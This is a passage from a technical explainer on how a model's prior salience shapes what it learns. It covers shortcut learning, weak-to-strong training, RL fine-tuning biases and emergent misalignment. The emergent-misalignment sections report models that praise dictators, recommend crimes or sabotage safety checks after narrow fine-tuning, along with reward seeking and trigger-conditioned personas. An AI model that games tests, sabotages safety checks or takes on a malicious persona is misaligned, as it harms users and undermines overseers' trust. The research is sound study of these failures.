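More labels reduce the effect of the representation. Suppose the penalty of 1 per example above corresponds to 1,000 labels, and the total penalty stays fixed as labels are added. With 100,000 labels, the penalty per example is 0.01. The first student then learns 0.60y + 0.45z, and its accuracy falls to about 80%. The second student's accuracy rises to about 77%, so both are approaching the supervisor's 78%.

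Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a penalty, since the weights on high-variance features converge first.

### Measures of salience

Researchers usually measure salience in one of three ways before training.

| Measure | How to compute it | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Find the direction that separates the concept's classes, and measure how far the activations spread along it | Most of the spread may come from something else, such as the length of the text |
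| Linear decodability | Train a linear probe on trusted labels and score it on new inputs | Many concepts score close to 100%, and accuracy can hide differences in scale |
| Description length | Count the bits needed to send the concept's labels with the help of a probe | The result depends on the type of probe and on any preprocessing |

In the illustration, linear probes without a penalty would read both y and z perfectly from either representation. Linear decodability therefore predicts a tie in both cases, even though their outcomes are opposite, while variance predicts both outcomes correctly. Description length would also predict them if the probe had a ridge penalty, because the probe would need more labels to read the smaller feature. But people often rescale all features to the same variance before probing, which would make the two description lengths equal. The probe should therefore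 receive the activations in exactly the same form as the student's output layer.

Variance is a less useful predictor for a concept that has no direction of its own. For example, a representation might have a high-variance direction for the truth of each of two statements, but a linear probe on those two features can't decode the concept "exactly one of these two statements is true". A probe with a hidden layer can, so measuring description length with that kind of probe would show that the concept is extractable. A student that trains only a linear output layer still couldn't learn the concept, but full fine-tuning might make it learnable.

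A measure of salience should therefore match the planned training. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) similarly treats probing in general as a way to measure a representation's inductive bias, meaning which functions the representation makes easier to learn.

### Extractability against evidence

By 2020, studies of language models had shown that probes could read detailed grammatical features from pretrained representations, yet fine-tuned models often relied on superficial cues even when the better features were available. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha et al., 2021) proposed that two factors predict which feature a model will use, namely how extractable each feature is after pretraining and the evidence in the fine-tuning data.

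In the classification tasks, a target feature t determined the label, and a spurious feature s usually occurred with t. The training set contained sentences with both features, with neither, and with s alone, but never with t alone. The share of sentences with s alone measured the evidence against s as the rule for the label. If that share is 5%, then in a set of 1,000 sentences, t matches the label in all of them and s matches it in 950.

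Lovering and colleagues used description length to measure how easily a feature can be extracted from a representation. The fine-tuned models tended to rely on the more extractable feature, even when it predicted the labels less well. This explains why a model can rely on a spurious feature even when a probe can find the target feature in its representation, since the spurious feature may be much easier to extract.

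In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea by directly controlling each feature's predictivity and its salience, which they call availability. Each of their synthetic examples starts as two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the correct class. They multiply each feature by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the sum of the two resulting vectors is the network's input. Making the shortcut's vector longer makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the class.

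They trained small networks on 3,200 examples, with the core feature's predictivity fixed at 0.9. They then recorded each network's decisions on a grid of 900 points, half of them conflict cases in which the two features had opposite signs. A network's reliance on the shortcut is how closely its decisions follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. Because the features are correlated, even the best possible classifier may use the shortcut somewhat, so they subtracted that classifier's reliance from the network's to get the shortcut bias, which runs from −1 to 1.

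When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the available feature, the shortcut, even when it was less predictive. One illustrated network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature but had a predictivity of only 0.85.

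Linear networks showed little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce one. Hermann and colleagues also prove, for an approximation of wide two-layer networks, that networks with nonlinear ReLU units have the bias while linear networks don't. The student in the ridge illustration is linear and biased, but only because its penalty discourages large weights. Without a penalty, a linear model can compensate for a small feature with a large weight if it trains for long enough.

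The same preference appeared in images. The team trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the shortcut and core features. When the availability ratio, set by the shapes' sizes, was 4 to 1 in favour of the circle, the network relied too heavily on the circle even when its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds fill much of a photograph, which may help explain why image models so often rely on them.

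Hermann and colleagues set the availability of each feature by hand, but for a classifier trained on frozen activations, pretraining determines it. They also describe a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen in which two image features predicted the labels equally well. The networks usually came to favour the feature that had been easier to decode linearly before training.

### Rivals that are part of the right answer

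Unlike the spurious features in these experiments, many real ones are relevant to the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes the two kinds with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example would produce the label.

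A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because changing it leaves the sentiment the same. By contrast, removing the word "not" from a sentence that contradicts another can remove the contradiction, but adding it elsewhere often doesn't create one. Any correct concept has to use "not", so a student that relies on it has learned a rival concept only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

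This complicates both the measurement of predictivity and the conflict cases. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. They suspected that the model might instead rely on whether the sentences shared most of their words. On pairs with high word overlap where the correct answer was "no", the model scored 93.6% when the pairs came from MNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a dataset built to expose this shortcut. The HANS pairs also require the model to handle grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so the lower score doesn't show that the model had learned only to count shared words.

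### Group proportions in weak-to-strong training

A weak supervisor can learn a misleading correlation from its own training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how this affects the student. In Waterbirds, for example, a minority of the photographs break the correlation between the type of bird and the background. The effect on the student depends on the minority's share of the data that trained the supervisor, η_ℓ, and its share of the data that the supervisor labels for the student, η_u.

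Their theory covers linear models on frozen features. Both models can represent the task exactly, so the errors come from noise and limited data. The student also needs no more features than the supervisor to represent which group an input belongs to. If those features are unrelated to the supervisor's and the student has plenty of weak labels, the expected squared errors are proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } k + R\,(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 \qquad\quad \text{student: } 1 + R\,(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$$

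Here η_t is the minority share in the test set, k is one more than the number of features the supervisor uses for group membership, and R is the squared distance between the groups in those features, relative to the spread within each group.

For example, suppose k is 2, R is 20, the test set is balanced, and the supervisor learned from data with a 40% minority. The supervisor's error is then 2 + 20 × 0.1² = 2.2. A student whose data also has a 40% minority has an error of 1. If the student's data has only a 10% minority, its error is 1 + 20 × 0.3² = 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's. Adding more weak labels with the same mix doesn't help.

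The test proportion η_t doesn't appear in the student's formula. If the supervisor learned from data with a 5% minority, the student also does best when trained on data with a 5% minority, even if the test data is balanced. This is because a regression is most reliable near the average of its training data. A student that lacks the supervisor's group features learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the student's own data, and that average is most reliable when the two datasets have the same mix. If the two models represent the groups in similar ways, the best mix for the student can be different.

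Liu and colleagues tested this with five pretrained image models, training only a new output layer on each. Three of their four datasets linked birds, objects, or cats and dogs to backgrounds, and the fourth linked age to gender in photographs of faces. The original share of minority examples, which break these links, was between 0 and 5%.

- When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more over it as their own data became more balanced.
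- When the supervisor had learned from the original, unbalanced data, students gained most when their data was just as unbalanced, and the gain shrank as the data approached balance.

The second result means that collecting balanced inputs for a biased supervisor to label can make the student worse, because the supervisor is most likely to be wrong on the extra minority inputs. The same applies to the science answers. A conflict case makes correctness more predictive of the labels if the labeller marks it correctly, and makes confidence more predictive if the labeller goes by tone. Adding conflict cases therefore favours correctness only if the labeller gets more than half of them right.

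The researchers also propose a remedy that requires no information about which examples belong to the minority. After the usual training, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on their weak labels, using the loss

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where p is the probability that the student gives the weak label and q is a number between 0 and 1. This penalizes confident disagreement with the label less than ordinary cross-entropy does. At p = 0.01, cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.6, while this formula with q = 0.5 gives 1.8.

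The second round of training improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, models and group proportions. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across datasets, and was 21.1% on the worst-scoring group in Waterbirds. When biased supervisors labelled balanced data, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples. This selection tends to remove minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's mix.

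### The same bias under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own outputs instead of from labels. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) adapted the test from Lovering and colleagues to this setting in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. The continuation had to be positive if the prompt contained a target feature and negative otherwise. A separate model scored the continuation's sentiment to provide the reward.

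In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10. The target feature was a rating above 6, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. Other tasks used different pairs of features. For each pair, the researchers divided the spurious feature's description length by the target's, so a higher ratio meant the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature.

They first trained models on prompts that had both the target and spurious features or neither, so the reward was the same whichever feature a model relied on. On conflict cases, the trained models earned more reward when the ratio was higher. The researchers then added training prompts with only the spurious feature. When the target was easiest to extract, the models did well on such prompts without having seen any in training. As the target became harder to extract, the share of these prompts needed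 for high reward rose to 1% for telling "film" from "movie", 5% for the rating and 50% for a task that involved counting spaces.

The 50% figure overstates the result for counting spaces. When only the spurious feature is present, the correct continuation is negative, so a model that always writes negative text scores perfectly on those prompts without having learned the target. At that proportion, the target is present in only a quarter of the training prompts, so always writing negative text is correct three quarters of the time. GPT-2 seems to have learned something like this, because its reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features.

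Prompts with the target alone are therefore a better test. On these prompts, more evidence clearly helped in the rating task but not in most of the others. Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature and tested only one spurious feature at a time.

Reinforcement learning adds another condition, which is that the reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for some trait of a response, T its average over all responses, and ω the probability of a response after a training update divided by its probability before. The average of ω is 1 and the new average of the trait is 𝔼[ωs], so the change is

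$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation for a trait whose score for a given response doesn't change during training. For a trait that is either present or absent, it becomes

$$\Delta T = T(1-T)\,(\omega_{\text{present}} - \omega_{\text{absent}})$$

where the last two terms are the average ω of responses with and without the trait. Their difference depends on how well the trait predicts reward, among other things, and T(1 − T) depends on how common the trait already is. If each update multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.5, a trait that starts in 10% of responses reaches half of them after five or six updates. One that starts in 0.1% of responses takes 17. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of dependence on the starting model "rich-get-richer dynamics".

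Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. After 100 updates, the team checked whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

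So the hint, which was right only half of the time, beat a concept that was always right. Copying a letter is far easier for a small model than working out (36 + 22) × 6. The model may often have been unable to do the arithmetic, so that following the hint was its best strategy. A fair comparison of predictivity therefore has to use the answers the model can compute rather than those of a perfect solver.

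The equation closely matched the measured changes, but it requires the model's probabilities before and after each update. So it can attribute a change to selection after the update, but can't predict the change from the pretrained model alone.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

A reinforcement learning run usually covers many environments, such as different kinds of coding or research tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and then doing it.

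Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced on all of them. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced on only 100 attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced on all 10,000.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, turns this intuition into a toy model. It tracks how often the trained model reasons about reward in each environment, how well it performs with and without that reasoning, and how much each of these carries over to other environments. In simulations, reward-seeking could win from a very low starting probability if there were enough environments. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor.

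This result assumes that reasoning about reward improves performance on average at the start, and that the skill transfers to new environments at least as well as local skills do. The model also ignores how hard the strategy is to learn. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Doing what the user intended is another strategy that can work in every environment. Varied environments favour general strategies over local ones, but which general strategy wins depends on how well each predicts reward and how salient it is to begin with.

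The evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of a model from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader and another authority, such as its users, wanted different things, and later versions acted more in line with what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Testing the prediction would require varying the number of environments while holding computing power fixed, which neither experiment did.

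### Whether salience is a circular explanation

Saying that the student learned the most salient concept is circular if "salient" just means "what the student learned". EleutherAI's suggestion that repeated relabelling would settle on the most salient function has the same problem unless there is a way to identify that function without using the result of the relabelling.

Researchers can answer the charge by measuring salience before training, writing down which concept should win, and then testing the trained student on conflict cases. The experiments above come close to this. Hermann and colleagues set availability themselves. Lovering and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues used description lengths from the pretrained model, which could have been unrelated to how the fine-tuned models behaved.

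The measurement can also predict how much evidence it takes to change the outcome. In the earlier calculation for the science answers, a confident tone took 24 fewer bits to specify than correctness, and each conflict case marked correctly favoured correctness by a factor of 9, or about 3.2 bits. Eight more conflict cases marked correctly than marked by tone should therefore be enough to make the student follow correctness. If the student still followed tone after a surplus of several hundred, the estimate of salience or the theory behind it would be wrong. The surplus needed in real fine-tuning is unlikely to be exactly eight, but pairs of concepts with a larger gap in bits should need more evidence, as they generally did in the GPT-2 experiments.

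A successful prediction means most under full fine-tuning, because a linear student on frozen activations does almost the same computation as a linear probe.

Detecting a concept in the student's representations is also not enough to show that the student will prefer it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on sentences whose labels fit a grammatical feature and a superficial one equally well. Models pretrained on relatively little text already represented grammatical features, but models needed far more text before they reliably preferred them. For models between these two stages, a probe for the grammatical feature alone would have misleadingly suggested that they would prefer it.

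*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) compared pairs of concepts directly by prompting models with solved examples that fit both concepts equally well and recording which one the models used on new inputs. The original GPT-3 and an instruction-tuned version both generally preferred the sentiment of a sentence to its length or to the presence of a word such as "food". On two tasks that required understanding a pair of texts, the original version tended to prefer superficial features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version preferred the meaning. Neither had a clear preference on a dataset of online comments.

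For the science answers, the prompt would contain confident answers marked correct and hesitant answers marked incorrect, followed by a confident answer that is false. This takes minutes, but a preference in a prompt may differ from the one that fine-tuning produces, so it helps to compare the two on a few pairs of concepts first. The GPT-3 versions also differed from each other, which is a reason to run the test on the exact model that will be fine-tuned.

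Probes and prompts can only compare concepts that someone has thought to test. Principal component analysis needs no labels, and reading the inputs at the two ends of each direction it finds may suggest other concepts to test. This method will miss concepts that have no high-variance direction of their own.

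## Why narrow training data can teach a broad trait

Even accurate labels can leave open how broadly a model should apply what it learns from them. Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contains a hidden security flaw. The rule "write insecure code when asked for code" fits every example, but so does the trait "harm the user", which would also affect answers about health, money and politics. Because all the examples are about programming, they don't rule out either one. If both fit equally well, which one the model learns depends on its prior.

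### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues ran this experiment on GPT-4o in 2025, and the model learned the broad trait. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that models fine-tuned this way praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious, on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

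They also trained models on two kinds of control data. One was secure code, and the other was the same vulnerable code, but with the user asking for it for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither had the broad effect.

Bayes' rule may explain why the course made a difference. A helpful assistant almost never slips a security flaw into code for someone who wants a working program, so the original examples are strong evidence against helpfulness. But a helpful assistant does supply flawed code when the user asks for it, so examples with that request fit helpfulness as well as they fit malice, and a chat model starts with a strong prior towards helpfulness.

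This control didn't work in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same two datasets, and 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned with the original data, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% with the course version.

The broad effect also appears outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on incorrect advice in any of these fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct advice didn't. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

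Weak labels mix right and wrong answers, so it matters how many wrong answers it takes to cause misalignment. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. These errors were deliberate and written by a language model. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on mistakes made by people, such as wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Among the resulting models that still gave coherent answers, misalignment stayed below 1%. Ordinary labelling errors may therefore be much less likely than deliberate ones to teach a malicious trait.

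### Persona features

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are called features, and many of them respond to a recognizable kind of text. The team went through these steps:

1. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on part of its pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features.
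2. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept 1,000 that had become more active.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o along each of these directions and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while at least 90% of the answers stayed coherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

The strongest feature, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature alone also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

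Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to represent many kinds of character during pretraining. Amplifying a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the training loss, but the character also affects answers on every other subject.

Their reinforcement learning experiments support this. A grader rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". If so little information can bring out the trait, it probably has a short description in terms of what the model already represents.

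Evidence also suggests that the features come from ordinary web text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

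The broad trait can be subtler than open villainy. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests, its misalignment score on the main questions was 0%. But it was more likely to sabotage safety checks and to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have. The toxic persona feature was also more active than in a model trained on honest answers, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

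### A shared direction, with exceptions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a simpler kind of internal evidence in 2025. They took a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned answers and subtracted the average on its aligned ones:

$$d = \bar h_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{\text{aligned}}$$

Wang and colleagues report that adding d to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and that removing d from models trained on other bad data made them more aligned. This suggests that different narrow datasets led to much the same internal change.

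Nadaf looked for such a structure before fine-tuning by running the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. In four unrelated domains, including code, these differences lay in strongly overlapping subspaces. When Nadaf added the shared subspace to the model without any fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but it also prevented the narrow behaviour. The model had already been through instruction training, so this doesn't prove that pretraining alone created the structure.

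However, fine-tuning on different narrow datasets doesn't always produce a shared direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

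These results are compatible with Nadaf's. Nadaf measured how an unmodified model represents a reckless speaker, and Li and colleagues measured what fine-tuning changed. A model can represent reckless coders and reckless doctors in similar ways even if training on insecure code changes something else. Similar directions also wouldn't show that two models compute their answers in the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that different components could be responsible.

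### Narrow and general solutions

A model might learn the broad trait because it can't represent the narrow rule, or because training reaches the trait more easily. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Plain fine-tuning didn't teach the model the narrow rule, but adding a penalty for changing its answers in other fields did, so the model was able to represent the rule.

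They then compared the two solutions on efficiency (how low the training loss gets for a given size of parameter change) and stability (how well the solution holds up under small disturbances). The general solution did better on both. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as much easier to achieve, and *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* notes that it consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data.

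An invented example shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose training on bad medical advice has to raise a model's output by 1, and can do so through two features. The persona feature has size 3 and is present in every conversation. The medical feature has size 1 and is present only in medical conversations. With weights a and b on the two, the squared error is

$$(1 - 3a - b)^2$$

A weight of 0.3 on the persona feature alone gives an error of 0.01. The same weight on the medical feature alone gives an error of 0.49, and reducing that to 0.01 takes a weight of 0.9. With a ridge penalty of 1, training puts a weight of a = 3/11 on the persona feature and b = 1/11 on the medical feature. The output rises by 0.91 on medical questions and 0.82 on all others, so 90% of the change carries over to subjects absent from training.

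Such a penalty acts as a prior centred on the starting model, so a solution that needs a smaller change has a higher prior probability. In this sense, the efficiency comparison measures the model's preference for the general trait, with the size of the change indicating salience. But the starting model was a chat model, so some of the preference may come from later training rather than pretraining.

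Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could lead plain fine-tuning to a narrower solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 schedules (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*), and none gave meaningfully better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This covers only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that the preference for a broad solution doesn't depend on a particular schedule.

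The preference matters so much only because the data contain nothing about other subjects, which real training data usually cover. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who object that purely narrow data are an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in benign data.

### Broad traits from harmless data

If a model learns a broad trait because the trait is easy to reach, harmless examples should sometimes teach one too. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) reports such cases. In one dataset, the prompts ask for the name of a bird and the responses give one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4.1 took on the persona of someone from the 19th century in unrelated conversations. The model learned something closer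 to "it is the 19th century" than to "give old names for birds", though both fit the data equally well.

The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a way to strengthen it in two small ones, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. They put the user name Michael in front of each request that had an outdated answer. Trained on 600 of these examples alone, the models showed the persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. The team then added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use today. The rate for Michael rose to 72% in Qwen and 77% in Gemma, but stayed low for other users. (The judge was lenient, so the increase is more reliable than the exact rates.)

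Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression. In the first dataset, the bird-naming task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the old-fashioned answers. They assume that the task is the larger feature, so it gets most of the credit, and the persona hardly appears in conversations about anything else. The added examples show the same task without the persona, which shifts the credit to the name. In their model, the share of the trait that appears when Michael asks about something else is

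$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here n_p is the number of examples with the trait, n_c is the number without it, and q is how similar the two kinds are. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty discourages using the task and the name, respectively. If we set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, L is 3% with 5,000 examples that have the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matched examples without the trait raises L to 76%.

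The reasoning is the same as in the medical example, but here the largest feature is specific to the task, so the model learns the narrow solution. The general solution is easier only when the model has a large enough general feature. Contrasting data can also make a trait narrower. Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which 90 examples taught a model a persona that appeared everywhere. With 3,000 ordinary examples mixed in, the persona appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger.

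Some of these effects don't need any training. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B as questions and answers. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The effect also appeared in two other models. But they also report that prompting failed with the bird names and with two other datasets from the original paper, so testing with prompts can miss a trait that fine-tuning would teach.

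### Lost safety training, inference or a persona

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes an explanation of emergent misalignment that doesn't involve a persona, in which fine-tuning may damage the safety training that made the model harmless. Some evidence supports this. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in specific domains and found that misalignment spread to other domains. Zhang and colleagues found that misaligned models tended to do worse on the questions where the original pretrained model did worse, though the average correlation was only about 0.3.

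Lost safety training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and training on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Training on the same amount of correct advice didn't cause broad misalignment in either version, so further training alone isn't enough to cause it. Lost safety training also doesn't explain why training on old bird names would produce a 19th-century persona.

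A second explanation is that the model infers what sort of author would write the training examples and then answers as that author. The security-course control supports this in GPT-4o. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) also supports it with an experiment that put eight harmful texts on finance or sports into a prompt. The assistant's later answers were misaligned 32 to 34% of the time when the texts appeared as its own earlier answers, but only about 1% of the time when the same texts appeared as documents. This fits the explanation because only the earlier answers were evidence about the assistant. The experiment changed no weights, so lost safety training played no part.

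Nadaf's results for fine-tuning are less clear. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the course version did, but after full training the model's answers didn't show that difference.

Inference and the salience of a persona are compatible explanations because they correspond to the two factors in Bayes' rule. The examples provide evidence about their author (the likelihood), and some authors are more probable than others before the model sees any examples (the prior). A careless author who knows little about security could also have written the insecure code. If the model becomes malicious instead, the malicious author must have had a higher prior or fitted the examples better.

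Li and colleagues object to the idea of a persona. They fine-tuned six models on narrow harmful data and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They also rewrote the same training content in different formats, and found that code caused about half as much misalignment as advice. If fine-tuning changed the model's whole character, the harm shouldn't depend on a prompt's distance from the training data or on the format of that data.

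They also compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of getting harmful answers by prompting. The table shows the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
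| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning differs fundamentally from adopting an evil persona. Their evidence for this difference is weaker than the averages suggest, because instructing Olmo to be evil gave the same correlation as fine-tuning it. The correlations also come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer with the best result, so the harmfulness of a single answer is harder to predict.

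The results fit a persona that combines with narrower features, and they rule out one that is equally strong everywhere. In the medical example, the change was larger on medical questions than on others. If the model also has a feature for requests for advice, training on bad medical advice will affect financial advice more than it affects code.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but this was largely because the responses differed in length. That casts some doubt on a result from Wang and colleagues, who realigned GPT-4o with only 120 examples of secure code. Misalignment rates also depend on the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore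 measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It also reports capability and coherence, since a model that has merely become worse at answering can look misaligned.

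## Training with easy labels or none

People can avoid passing on some of their mistakes by not labelling cases they can't judge. They can label only easy cases and hope the student generalizes to hard ones, or they can supply no labels and search for a labelling that is consistent according to the pretrained model. But both approaches give up evidence about which concept people want, so the outcome depends more on which concepts are salient in the pretrained model.

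### How salience takes over

In the earlier ridge regression example, the two features had variances of 9 and 1/9. Each feature's shrinkage factor is its variance divided by the sum of its variance and the penalty per label. With a fixed total penalty, the penalty per label grows as the number of labels falls.

| Labels | Penalty per label | Factor for the larger feature | Factor for the smaller feature | Ratio |
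|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.011 | 43 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.083 | 0.0011 | 74 |

With ten labels, the student keeps 74 times as much of the salient concept as of the other, even before accounting for chance variation in such a small sample. With no labels, the posterior under Bayes' rule is the same as the prior.

Which cases people label can matter more than how many they label. Suppose the labeller of the science answers marks only those on familiar topics, which make up half of the 1,000 answers and include half of the 200 on which tone and truth disagree. These 500 labels are all correct. Correctness matches all of them and confidence matches only 400, whereas the two concepts matched the same number of labels in the full set. The 100 mismatches provide about 317 bits of evidence against confidence, far more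 than the 24 bits by which the earlier calculation favoured it.

But "this labeller would call the answer correct" also matches all 500 labels. It differs from the truth only on topics unfamiliar to the labeller, which now have no labels, so which of the two the model learns depends on which is more salient.

### Training on easy cases

To find out how far easy labels go, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after training them on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. They defined the supervision gap recovered (SGR) as

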